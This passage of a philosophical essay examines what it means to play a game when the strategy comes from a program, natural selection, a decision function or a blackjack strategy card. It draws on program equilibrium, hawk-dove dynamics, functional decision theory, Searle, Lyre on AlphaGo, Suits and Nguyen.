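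The problem is that neither machine uses its state for punishing defectors while both cooperate. That state resembles the card's entries for piles of eight and four sticks, except that keeping it lowers the player's payoff. The machine has no reason to drop a state and no way to do so. Rubinstein also required each player's choice of machine to remain the best one at every stage of the game, as if the player could swap machines partway through. He proved that steady cooperation cannot be a solution under that condition. The result depends on each machine having a player who is still free to replace it.

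In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz describes two players who face a prisoner's dilemma that they will play only once. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of both programs as input and outputs a move. For example, a player might submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects if they differ.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and both get 3 points. If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so the opponent's program defects. The player who switched then gets 1 point if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so the arrangement permits cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

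In the ordinary one-shot game, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting doesn't change the other's move. Here, switching programs changes the other program's move, because the other program reads the new one. But the programs compare only their text, not the function it encodes, so an extra blank space in one makes them defect against each other. To cooperate, the players also have to choose exactly the same text. A commenter on *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* mentions a less brittle design, which cooperates if it can prove in a standard system of arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it.

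People are most inclined to drop the player altogether in work on programs that read one another. *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* arranges strategies in levels. At the lowest level a strategy is an action, at the next it is a reaction to the opponent's action, and above that it is a reaction to the opponent's whole way of reacting. The essay criticizes models in which an agent consists of a strategy plus a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), because the strategy need not be related to the utility function, and it concludes that "an agent is just the strategy".

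Once Tennenholtz's two programs are running, it seems we can predict their moves without knowing what either player wanted. But knowing that both programs output "cooperate" doesn't explain why the pair is an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither player would gain by switching programs, and whether a player would gain depends on their preferences, which the payoffs represent.

### Hawks, doves and natural selection

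In biology, no such player chooses the strategy. A simple case is the hawk–dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the standard version. Two animals meet over a resource. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it is injured or the other animal backs down, while a dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. Suppose the resource adds 2 to an animal's fitness (roughly, its expected number of offspring) and an injury subtracts 4. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 4, so each averages −1.

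| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the animals meet at random, offspring inherit their parent's strategy, and a share p of the population are hawks. If F is the fitness an animal has before any contest, then hawks have an average fitness of W_H = F + 2 − 3p and doves have W_D = F + 1 − p. Write W for the average over the whole population. The replicator equation gives the rate at which the share of hawks changes:

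dp/dt = p(W_H − W)/W

Hawks become more common when they do better than average and rarer when they do worse. Putting in the payoffs turns the equation into

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)/W

which is positive when p is below one half and negative when it is above. If F is 5, for instance, a population with 10% hawks will have about 11.2% in the next generation, and one with 90% will fall to about 88.4%. From any mixed starting point the population settles at half hawks and half doves. In general the share of hawks is the value of the resource divided by the cost of injury, as long as the injury costs more than the resource is worth.

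Maynard Smith called a strategy that can persist in this way an evolutionarily stable strategy. If nearly all the animals follow it, no rare alternative can spread. In a population where every animal acts as a hawk half the time, at random, every alternative earns 0.5, so the first test is a tie. The second test compares how well the incumbent and the newcomer each do against the newcomer. If the newcomer acts as a hawk with probability q, the incumbent earns 1.5 − 2q against it, while the newcomer earns 1 − 2q² against its own kind. The difference is 2(q − ½)², which is positive unless the newcomer is identical to the incumbent.

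In these equations, natural selection selects the strategy. Each animal inherits its strategy rather than choosing it, and the population's make-up changes because some animals leave more offspring than others. Natural selection has no goal, so the resulting mixture need not be the best one for the animals. At the stable mixture, which is half hawks, both hawks and doves average 0.5 per contest. In a population of doves, every animal would average 1, but a single hawk there would get 2 every time and its descendants would spread.

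Hammerstein, Hagen and Laubichler (2006), in *The Strategic View of Biological Agents*, point out that you can't tell from a strategy's mathematical form where it came from. Evolution, learning, reasoning or an astrologer's advice could each have produced it. Their example of an evolved strategy is the wild radish, which puts about ten times as much mustard oil into its new leaves after caterpillars start eating it. This is a rule from information to action in the same sense as the blackjack card, but nobody thinks the plant chose it by comparing alternatives.

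Even if natural selection selects the strategies, theorists disagree about which things are the players. Organisms are the obvious candidates, since they meet, fight, and get injured, which makes them players in the ordinary sense. They do not select their strategies, but a player need not do so, just as someone can play blackjack from a borrowed strategy card without having devised the strategy.

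On a second reading, the players are genes. Genes persist as copies through many generations, so it is natural to count them as the ones that benefit. Critics reply that simple molecules cannot turn information into action, as a strategy requires. Hammerstein and colleagues think this underrates molecules, whose interactions depend on context and timing in ways that are hard to understand without strategic ideas. The gene reading works best for genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the organism. It adds little in hawk–dove, because the model leaves out how genes produce fighting. Hammerstein and colleagues also mention biologists who treat whole social groups as players.

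The third reading, the encyclopedia's, is that the strategies are the players. *SIUE's A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, a teaching page, similarly describes the notion of a player as "displaced by that of strategy". There is good reason to talk this way, since the replicator equation follows the share of each strategy and ignores individual animals. But a strategy in the strict sense is a function, and it is the animals carrying it that multiply. W_H is an average over hawks, and "hawk earns 2 against dove" is short for saying that an animal playing hawk earns 2 against an animal playing dove. The encyclopedia's sentence partly supports this, since it says that the executors receive the immediate costs and benefits.

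Naming the carriers separately also shows differences that the shares hide. "Half hawks" could describe a population in which half the animals always fight, or one in which every animal fights half the time. Hammerstein and colleagues describe a real case of this kind in Pacific salmon, whose males are either large fighters called hooknoses or small males called jacks. Biologists first thought that a genetic difference determined a male's form, and theorists also considered something like a coin toss. Later work favoured a third explanation, that males with enough fat at an early age tend to become jacks. If so, all the males follow a single strategy, and the two forms are different moves within it.

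### The twin who computes the same thing

Decision theory, the study of how one ought to choose, includes a bolder proposal that the one who chooses is in some sense the rule. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduces it with a prisoner's dilemma between perfect psychological twins. The twins cannot communicate, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

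Under causal decision theory, the leading rival view, an agent should consider only what her act would cause. Her act cannot affect her twin's, and she gets an extra thousand by defecting whatever the twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and both leave with $1,000. Under functional decision theory, she should instead treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that her twin is also computing. If the function's output is "cooperate", both will cooperate. She prefers that outcome, so she cooperates and gets the million.

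Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss an agent whose choice someone predicts using an accurate model of her. They compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, a comparison that also fits the twins. If both calculators work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will display 7336, though neither causes the other to. When the agent imagines deciding differently, she is supposed to imagine a different output wherever the function is running, much as one would have to imagine both displays changing. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares accordingly describe functional decision theorists as thinking of agents as instances of a decision algorithm.

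The twins resemble Tennenholtz's two programs, but they cooperate for a different reason. In the program game, players can submit any program, and a causal decision theorist can submit the one that looks for an exact copy because the opponent's program will read it and react. The twins are already copies, so they don't choose a program to submit, and neither can affect what the other does.

In functional decision theory, a function selects the agent's act, and the agent does not select that function. *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* proposed that decision theory is about which source code one ought to be running. A commenter objected that an agent who follows the theory never chooses her algorithm, only what the fixed algorithm will output. The algorithm must come from somewhere else, such as an engineer, an upbringing or a period of reflection. The gains of a million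 dollars each go to the twins, not to the function, which cannot spend money.

Soares accepts much of this separation. In a 2022 exchange with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares distinguished a person from the much smaller decision algorithm inside them, and argued that the algorithm two twins share controls them both, while neither twin controls the other. When Carlsmith asked whether a person doesn't control the algorithm's output, Soares answered that "the algorithm controls the output of me". Soares allowed that when someone is still wavering between theories, far more of the person is involved in the choice, so the person and the algorithm are nearly the same.

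In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that the theory addresses the wrong question. Suppose you could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and no such situation will ever arise again. According to the theory, you should refuse, since people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz finds this insane, because it is too late to avoid the blackmail. An engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime might build one that refuses. But the engineer is choosing among designs and the agent is choosing whether to pay, so a good answer to the engineer's problem need not be a good answer to the agent's.

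Schwarz adds that the engineer wouldn't necessarily pick functional decision theory either. It would be a poor design in a world where somebody punishes agents who follow it. The engineer could also build a causal decision theorist who cares about other people. In Schwarz's version, the twins serve 2 years between them if both stay silent and 10 years in every other case, so if each cared about the other's prison sentence as much as her own, staying silent would never lead to a worse total.

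William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a harsher example. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box because, if your algorithm's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there. MacAskill holds that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one, and that a theory which denies this has failed.

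Defenders reply that the example puts the choice too late. Abram Demski, in a comment under the critique, argued that one should judge a policy by its expected results before the predictor acts, using the probabilities that define the problem. Judged this way, "take the left box even if there is a bomb in it" saves $100 almost every time, with a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of a horrible death. It is the better policy unless dying is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Soares, discussing similar cases, replied that the supposedly better option does not exist, because an agent who imagines defecting while her exact twin cooperates is imagining something that cannot happen. He conceded to Carlsmith that a critic may fairly call this view of what is possible plain wrong.

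I find Soares's reply convincing for twins who really are exact copies, and much less so for the bomb.

 The bomb is in plain view, and the predictor can be wrong, so nothing rules out the case in which it explodes.

MacAskill's other main objection is that there may be no fact about whether a predictor is running your algorithm. He gives the example of a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever an ordinary one displays none, and the reverse. The two calculators are running the same algorithm if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different ones if it has its usual meaning, and MacAskill argues that no further fact settles the matter. The objection does little to weaken the case of the twins, because they are exact physical copies and any interpretation of one applies equally to the other. It matters much more when the predictor has only a rough model of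 you, or relies on the fact that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. Demski replied that other decision theories also run into trouble once the agent is a physical program that can reason about itself, and that functional decision theory at least addresses the difficulty.

The dispute continued in 2026. In June, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* attacked the suggestion that someone facing a predictor might, for all they know, be the predictor's simulation. It argued that the person can rule this out because they are conscious and the simulation, by stipulation, is not. A commenter denied this. In July, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposed, as a compromise, leaving the question of which act is rational to the older theories and treating the new one as an account of which commitments a person would have wanted to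 make in advance. This keeps the new theory's recommendations, including the one about the bomb, but the chooser is again a person, who selects a policy at one time and keeps to it later.

### When it is safe to say that a strategy plays

"Tit for tat won" is acceptable in a report of a tournament because it is short for "Rapoport's program collected more points than the other entries." "Hawks can invade a population of doves" also expands easily into a statement about animals and their offspring. A good test of such a phrase is to write it out, naming who carries the strategy, who or what selects it, and who benefits, and then check whether the argument still holds.

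Sometimes the individual following a strategy does not select it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a model, due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which animals stand in a line and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Lone cooperators die out, but groups of four or more do better than the defectors around them and spread until they have taken over nearly the whole line. The article warns that this result holds only while the animals are stuck with their programming. If they became clever enough to look at their own payoffs, they might notice that each would do better by defecting, and cooperation could collapse unless they also developed norms to protect it. The strategies and payoffs would be the same, but the animals would now be selecting their own strategies.

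People can misplace credit and blame in the same way. If a chess program loses because of a bad rule, it matters whether the rule came from a programmer, a training process, or a language model, since language models now write some game programs. We can always trace the causes further back, since Rapoport's liking for reciprocity presumably had causes too. When judging a case, we should usually stop at the nearest person or process that would have changed the strategy if the results had been different. For tit for tat that was Rapoport, and for the hawks it is natural selection, which changes strategies in response to results but has no goals.

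## Deciding what counts as playing

People can play with strategies that others worked out, so finding the selector does not settle who is playing. Whether someone or something plays depends on what one requires of a player. On the least demanding view, a player only has to make moves. On more demanding views, a player must also follow the rules, know that there is a game, care about it, or accept its rules for the sake of playing.

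Lantz's cases are a good test of these views: the card, the dealer, the dog playing fetch, the small child, and the reluctant fourth at bridge. Most people are more confident that a small child can play a game than they are in any theory of playing, so anyone defending a theory that excludes the child needs to explain why the child isn't playing.

### Making the moves

On the behavioural view, a player is anything that makes permitted moves from a seat in the game. The card is not a player because it makes no moves. The reluctant fourth counts, since attitude is irrelevant, and so does the dog, to the extent that fetch has moves. The dealer counts only if the dealer's place is a seat, which is doubtful because the dealer has no choices to make and nothing to win. Small children often make illegal moves, so the condition has to allow a few if they are to count as players.

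People who write about game programs usually talk as if this view were correct. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, reports that commentators found AlphaGo's play very strong and its style refreshing.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, gave a reason to take such talk seriously. One could try to predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or from its program, which he calls the design stance. But even in 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for their designers to predict in either way. An opponent's best hope was the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants checkmate, has information about the position, and will choose the most rational move. Dennett thought it misplaced to doubt whether the computer really has desires, because he claimed only that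 people can explain and predict its moves by ascribing desires to it. The predictions are the same if one calls the desires something else.

Nobody needs the intentional stance for the card or the dealer, because anyone who reads the card or learns the house rule knows the next move. The stance does work for animals, as in Dennett's example of a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another.

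One objection is that the intentional stance makes wanting to win depend on who is watching. A program for the counting game might always take the remainder after dividing by four. A novice might predict it best by assuming it wants to win, while someone who knows the trick needs only arithmetic. Dennett accepts this. The same person can take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance as its programmer and the physical stance as its repairer. But observers do not decide whether their predictions come true, and anyone who assumes a chess computer wants to lose will soon predict its moves wrongly.

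Dennett's argument therefore supports saying that the computer tries to win, in a thin sense. It doesn't show that trying in this sense is enough for playing. Dennett called the computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because the computer did nothing but chess.

### Following the rules

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished merely conforming to a rule from obeying it. Someone who does what a rule happens to require conforms to it, but obeys it only if they do so because they understand the rule and intend to comply. If ten sticks rolled off a table in ones, twos and threes, they would conform to the rules of the counting game, but nobody would say they had obeyed them.

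Sellars pointed out that people could not learn their first language by obeying its rules, because they would already need a language to understand them. He therefore described a kind of behavior between obeying a rule and merely conforming to it, in which a creature's movements occur because of a larger pattern, although the creature has no idea of the pattern. A dancing bee turns as it does because natural selection preserved the whole dance. Children pick up much of their language in a similar way, from adults who know the rules and correct the children's mistakes.

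The small child at a board game meets the intermediate standard, because the child's moves are roughly legal as a result of older players' corrections. The dog also meets it, if someone trained it to bring the ball back. So does AlphaGo. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, notes that AlphaGo's developers built in the rules of Go, so its moves are legal because of the rules and not by luck. If playing requires obedience in the full sense, AlphaGo and the dog are not playing, and the child has only a weak claim to be.

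The philosopher John Haugeland set the standard higher still in a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. He said that the moon follows a rule in the trivial sense that it keeps to its orbit. A computer does something more interesting, because it reliably behaves according to any rule it is given in the right code. People can do that too, but they can also refuse, whereas a computer cannot refuse to run its highest-priority program.

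Haugeland considered the reply that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just running a higher-priority program, and called it absurd, "and even vile". In his view, refusing on such grounds means distinguishing what one ought to do from what one was told to do, and taking responsibility for the difference. That may be right about responsibility, but it seems too strict a requirement for playing cards, since someone too timid ever to refuse an invitation to play bridge is still playing bridge.

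Following the rules can't be enough to count as playing. The dealer obeys them and could refuse to, yet Lantz's comparison of the dealer to a tennis net still seems apt.

### Knowing that it is a game

In a 1999 review for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle denied that anything like playing chess had happened inside Deep Blue. He held that Kasparov was "quite literally" playing, because he studied the board, planned, and no doubt thought about what winning would mean. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, used about 8,000 factors to score the final position in each line, and worked backwards from those scores to select the symbol for the best move. Searle wrote that these symbols represented chess positions only because the programmers used them that way, and that nothing in the computer prevented them from representing dance steps instead. He concluded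 that Kasparov's real competitors were the engineers and programmers.

Searle supported this with a thought experiment, the Chess Room. A man who does not know how to play chess is locked in a room. He receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent chess positions, looks them up in a book, and passes back the symbols that the book prescribes. If the book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside think he is a good chess player, but he understands nothing of chess. A computer running a chess program does no more than he does, so Searle concludes that no computer understands chess solely by running a program.

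The example of the man in the room is a good reason to require some knowledge before counting someone as playing. He is like the person with the blackjack card, except that he doesn't know there is a game, and that seems enough to make one hesitate to say he is playing.

The step from the man to the computer is weaker. Searle's original version of the argument concerned speaking Chinese, and Haugeland replied that nobody had ever suggested that the processor would understand anything. The hope was that the whole system would, and the man is only a part of it. According to Lyre, Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, so that the whole system was inside him, and would still only be shuffling symbols. This shows that the man would remain ignorant, but not that the system he carries out understands nothing, unless one assumes that he would know if it did. The roboticist Hans Moravec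 similarly complained in *Letter from Hans Moravec* (1999) that Searle was looking for understanding "in the wrong places". He estimated that a person following such rules by hand to hold a conversation might need 50,000 years of rote work, so it is hard to trust anyone's intuitions about the case.

Searle's conclusion is also about understanding chess, and it applies to playing only if playing requires understanding. *Jon Searle* (2002), a blogger's reply to the review, challenges that assumption with the example of a child who is playing for the first time and checks everything against a rule book. If the child is not yet playing chess, when does the child start? The post also imagines a player replacing the pieces with numbered bits of paper, then discarding the board, then remembering the position only as numbers. The player is still playing chess at the end, though by then they are handling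 much the same symbols as Deep Blue. Searle could reply that this player knows what the numbers stand for, but he has no equally good reply about the child.

Who counts as a player depends largely on how much knowledge the condition requires. If a player only has to realise that people are taking turns at something and that somebody will win, the child qualifies and the dog perhaps does not. If a player has to understand chess as Kasparov does, most people we ordinarily call chess players do not qualify.

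### Lyre on AlphaGo

Lyre starts from Searle's worry about meaningless symbols but finds it less serious for games than for language. The word "tree" refers to trees, which grammar alone can't tell you, but a knight in chess doesn't refer to anything. It is a knight because it differs from the other pieces and the rules give it a particular role. A system that has learned the roles therefore has all the meaning the game itself requires. This is a good answer to Searle's remark about dance steps, since dance steps that stood in exactly the same relations as chess moves would be a game of chess.

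Lyre's example of learning such roles is DQN, an earlier DeepMind program that played the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a wall to knock out its bricks. DQN had never encountered a real ball or wall and received only pixels, yet it discovered how to tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. If analysis of its network showed that it represented the ball and the wall by their roles, Lyre would credit it with those concepts in the sense that matters within the game.

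Even so, Lyre concludes that AlphaGo does not play Go. He bases this on a view he takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that rules exist only within a shared public practice in which people can correct one another. Wittgenstein imagined a god creating a copy of part of England that exists for only two minutes, in which a man does exactly what an English mathematician does when calculating. As Lyre reads Wittgenstein, this man is not calculating, because he belongs to no practice of mathematics. Similarly, AlphaGo does not belong to the practice of Go.

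One could object that AlphaGo is about as involved in Go as anything can be. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in a public match in 2016, and human players now take inspiration from its games, as *Learning to Play* reports. Lyre could reply that people also study books of old games, and those books do not take part in Go.

The more troubling objection is that the condition would exclude people because of their history. On this view, two inhabitants of the two-minute England who sat over a chessboard, thinking hard and wanting to win, would not be playing chess. Lyre acknowledges that Wittgenstein's position is radical and controversial. He also treats connection to a social practice as a matter of degree, and allows that translation programs acquire some of this connection indirectly by learning from texts that people wrote. By that reasoning, a language model trained on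 many texts about Go might better qualify as a player than AlphaGo, even if it played much worse.

### Caring about the result and the rules

In Haugeland's fuller account of games, playing requires commitment. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical essay on his book *Having Thought*, uses chess to explain this. A player needs everyday skills, such as recognising a rook and moving it, and the ability to tell whether what happens on the board follows the rules. The player must also refuse to put up with violations. If a rook turns up on a square it could not have reached, a committed player finds out what went wrong and corrects it, or gives up the game.

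The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith set a similar requirement for genuine intelligence. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him as saying that a system must be able to tell right from wrong, and that the difference must matter to the system itself. Smith called what computers do "reckoning" and reserved "judgment" for thinking by those who hold themselves answerable to the world. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) includes his example of someone who tells a computer to copy a file to a USB stick, which a trickster swaps just before the copying starts. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick because it cannot distinguish the stick its user meant from whatever is in the slot. A commenter on Lantz's essay cited Smith to support the idea that a player must notice, care and decide.

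The test cases show that caring who wins is separate from caring about the rules. Dealers insist on the rules all evening but don't have to care who wins. A small child may badly want to win and move a counter an extra square to do it. The reluctant fourth player may not care about winning but would probably object if somebody broke the rules. The dog cares about the ball, and it may bark when someone only pretends to throw it, but probably because it is disappointed rather than because it thinks someone has cheated.

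If playing requires caring who wins, some people at the card table aren't playing. A defender of this requirement can reply that caring need not be a feeling, and that it is enough for the result to guide what one does. The reluctant fourth player would then count as playing, since they presumably still try to take tricks. The chess computer in Dennett's example would count too. Requiring caring in a richer sense would exclude the computer, but also people who are bored or indifferent.

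Smith clearly meant the richer sense. He wrote that nothing matters to computers and that "They don't give a damn." Mitchell thinks this is still true of today's chatbots, because they have no self with anything at stake. But it is unclear how to check this. *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* says it is hard to tell when Smith is describing a specific mechanism and when he is leaving space for a future theory. Smith also associated judgment with wisdom, prudence and even virtue, and most card games don't require these qualities.

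Smith did not make judgment a condition for playing either. According to the summary at the head of his Scientific American article, *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, AIs can beat humans at sophisticated games but lack judgment. Perhaps reckoning is well suited to games.

*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* raises a different difficulty for Haugeland. On his account, anyone who changes the basic standards changes the game, so the standards can never be mistaken. The essay describes this as implausible for science but reasonable for chess. Even for chess, the account has the awkward implication that there are, strictly speaking, no illegal moves, which Haugeland accepts. On this view, a child who moves a knight like a bishop has not made a chess move at all.

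### Accepting the rules for the sake of the game

In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits summarized playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. *Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen, 2019) explains his full definition, which fits the counting game well. The "pre-lusory goal" is an outcome one can describe without saying how to achieve it, such as holding the last stick. The rules forbid the most efficient means, which here is grabbing all ten sticks at once. A player has the "lusory attitude" if they accept the goal and the restrictions for the sake of the activity these make possible, whereas someone who only wanted a stick would have no reason to accept the restrictions.

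Nguyen adds that people can take up an interest in winning and then drop it. At a board game night, they may fight over green tokens for two hours and then sweep them into a plastic bag. Nguyen calls such goals disposable ends. Achievement players, in his terms, want to win for its own sake or for what winning brings, such as money. Striving players want to win only so they can have the struggle. Nguyen plays racquetball with his spouse for health and enjoyment and tries hard to win, but he says he could sensibly turn down free lessons because they would spoil the match.

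The dealer has no lusory attitude, since the dealer accepts the rules as part of a job and has no goal in the hand. The dog comes close because it gives up the ball it has just caught and so gets to chase it again, but it is unclear whether the dog is accepting a restriction or has simply learned what makes people throw. The reluctant fourth accepts the rules so that the others can have their game. Whether that counts depends on whether a player must want the activity for themselves. A person who was truly forced to play would not be playing, even if nobody could tell from their bids, because Suits requires the attempt to be voluntary.

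Children again make it hard to say what counts as playing. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly and enjoyed it so much that he kept giving his father money in order to bankrupt him again. Nguyen says the boy had failed to grasp something essential about the motivation for playing games, because a player has to pursue the win wholeheartedly while the game lasts. If pursuing the win this way were necessary for playing, the boy would not have been playing Monopoly, which is hard to believe.

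Critics have objected that some games, such as the storytelling game Fiasco, contain no obstacles. Nguyen agrees, and treats Suits's definition as an account of one form of play, alongside make-believe. That is probably the best way to save the definition, but it means that something could lack the lusory attitude and still be playing.

AlphaGo lacks this attitude. It has a goal and works within the rules, but it never accepted either, and it has no wider set of interests to return to when the game is over. Nguyen does not say whether software could have the attitude. He deliberately leaves agency undefined and lists the agency of algorithms among the disputed cases.

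### What each condition excludes

| Condition | Card | Dealer | Dog | Small child | Reluctant fourth | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes moves in a seat | no | disputed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Moves as it does because of the rules | no | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| Understands the rules and chooses to obey | no | yes | no | partly | yes | no |
| Knows that it is a game | no | yes | doubtful | yes | yes | no |
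| Cares about the result | no | not necessarily | yes | yes | hardly | only in a thin sense |
| Insists on the rules | no | yes | no | unreliably | yes | no |
| Accepts the rules for the sake of the activity | no | no | doubtful | partly | depends on the reading | no |

Only the first two conditions rule out the card while clearly counting AlphaGo as a player. The others rule out AlphaGo, at least if read strictly, but most of them also make it doubtful whether the dog, the child or the reluctant fourth is playing.

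Excluding AlphaGo is also much easier than excluding all present software. A current chatbot can explain the rules of blackjack, tell it from gin rummy, object to an illegal move and decline to play. To rule it out, one has to require that its knowledge be conscious, as Searle would, or that the game matter to it, as Smith would. Requiring consciousness would not exclude any people. But Searle conceded in his review that he could not prove that a computer, or even his chair, is not conscious, so this requirement is hard to apply to a disputed case.

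For everyday purposes, a modest condition is probably best. A player has a place in the game, has something to win or lose, and makes moves in response to the rules and the state of play. This condition includes the child, the reluctant fourth and, loosely, the dog, but excludes the card and the dealer. AlphaGo meets all of it, except perhaps having something to win or lose.

Any condition for playing has to be stated, because people can reach the same verdict for unrelated reasons. Lyre says Deep Blue did not play chess because it calculated by fixed rules and never learned, but he says AlphaGo does not play Go because it stands outside the practice of Go. Making Deep Blue learn from its own games would have met the first objection but not the second. Presumably, Lantz would change his mind about a program that noticed it was losing and did something about it, but Searle would not. If someone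 says only that a program "doesn't really play", nobody can check the claim, because they have not said which of these changes would prove them wrong.

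## Judging a person who follows someone else's strategy

A person following a blackjack strategy card has a place in the game, money to lose and moves to make, which is enough to count as playing on any modest account. Some people still hesitate to call it playing because somebody else worked out all the moves. Whether they are right depends on what the follower still has to do.

### What is left for the follower

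Suppose a customer bets $10 and receives a 7 and a 5, and the dealer shows a 5. The customer has already chosen blackjack, a table and a stake, and the strategy card doesn't cover those choices. The customer adds up the hand, checks that it contains no ace, finds the entry for 12 against a 5, and signals that they will stand. They then win or lose the $10 and decide whether to bet again.

Using the strategy card takes a little skill. An ace and a 6 make 17, but basic strategy is to draw, because the ace can count as 1 instead of 11 and so one more card cannot take the hand over 21. A beginner who treats the hand as an ordinary 17 will look in the wrong row and stand.

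The customer can also ignore the card. After losing six hands in a row, they might draw on 12 against a 5 because they have a hunch.

The dealer also adds up cards and applies someone else's rule, so those tasks don't make the customer a player. Unlike the dealer, the customer has a stake in the hand and may depart from the rule.

The difference between a strategy and the agent who follows it also explains why nobody credited Aja Huang with AlphaGo's four wins against Lee Sedol in 2016. Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur Go player, sat across the board from Lee, read AlphaGo's moves from a screen and placed its stones. A visitor who knew nothing about the match would have taken him for Lee's opponent.

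Huang's job was to pass on whatever AlphaGo chose. That is a better explanation of why Huang was not the player than the fact that Huang didn't think of the moves, since the customer with the card didn't think of them either. If Huang had put a stone on a different point, even a better one, that would have been an error in relaying the move, and the organisers would presumably have corrected it. If Huang had been free to overrule AlphaGo, it would have been more natural to call Huang a player with a very strong adviser.

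Chess has an official version of Huang's role. The Laws of Chess published by FIDE, the international chess federation, describe a game between two opponents "who move their pieces". But FIDE's rules for electronic boards allow a player who cannot move the pieces to provide an assistant to do it. The assistant makes every physical move without becoming one of the two opponents.

Software can leave the follower with even less to do than a card does. ASA's *GTOHero Ltd*, a ruling by the British advertising regulator, describes a 2025 advertisement for a poker app that "tracks your game and then tells you what to do". Someone using such an app doesn't need to read the hand. They are still the player, because they choose to enter the game, risk their own money and can ignore the advice, but their results are very weak evidence of how well they play poker.

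### Calculating one entry on the card

Looking up the entry for 12 against a 5 takes a few seconds, but working out what it should be took much longer. Roger Baldwin, Wilbert Cantey, Herbert Maisel and James McDermott, who published the strategy in 1956, had been soldiers at Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army base in Maryland. They used desk calculators to compare the expected results of standing and drawing for each hand and each visible dealer's card, and they also had to consider doubling the bet and splitting pairs.

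The comparison for 12 against a 5 is manageable if we assume that the cards come from an endless deck and the dealer stands on every 17. A dealer who shows a 5 then goes over 21 about 41.64% of the time. A player who stands on 12 wins only when that happens, because any dealer total from 17 to 21 beats 12. The expected loss from standing is therefore about 16.7 cents per dollar bet (0.5836 − 0.4164).

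If the player draws instead, the result depends on the card.

| Card drawn | Chance | New total | Expected result per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, jack, queen or king | 4/13 | over 21 | −1.000 |
| Ace, 2, 3 or 4 | 4/13 | 13 to 16 | −0.167 |
| 5 | 1/13 | 17 | −0.045 |
| 6 | 1/13 | 18 | +0.200 |
| 7 | 1/13 | 19 | +0.440 |
| 8 | 1/13 | 20 | +0.670 |
| 9 | 1/13 | 21 | +0.892 |

The second row assumes the player stands on the new total, which is better than drawing again. Multiplying each result by its chance and adding the products gives an expected loss of about 19.3 cents. Standing also loses money on average, but 2.6 cents less, so the card's entry is "stand".

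The table leaves out most of the calculation. To get the figure of 41.64%, someone has to add up the chances of every sequence of cards that takes the dealer over 21, and the values for totals of 17 to 21 require similar sums. In some entries, the two moves are also much closer in value than they are here. With 12 against a dealer's 4, standing loses about 21.1 cents and drawing loses about a quarter of a cent more, so even a small arithmetic error could have put the wrong move on the card.

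The follower benefits from this work without having to understand it. If asked why they stood on 12 against a 4, they may only be able to say that they were following the card. Baldwin and colleagues deserve the credit for the quality of the move, but the follower is the one who wins or loses the $10.

### What the rules on outside help protect

Game organizers differ on how much help a follower may have, and the rules of chess are among the strictest. Under FIDE's *Article 11*, players are "forbidden to use any notes, sources of information or advice" during a game. A player found carrying an unapproved electronic device at the venue loses the game, unless the event has set a milder penalty. The wording may change, since FIDE (2026) announced in August that a working group would discuss a new draft of the Laws.

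The usual reason for this rule is that a chess game should show which player can find better moves, and reading moves from a note doesn't show this. But the rule does not require players to think of their own moves. A player may memorise an opening that other people or computers worked out and repeat it at the board.

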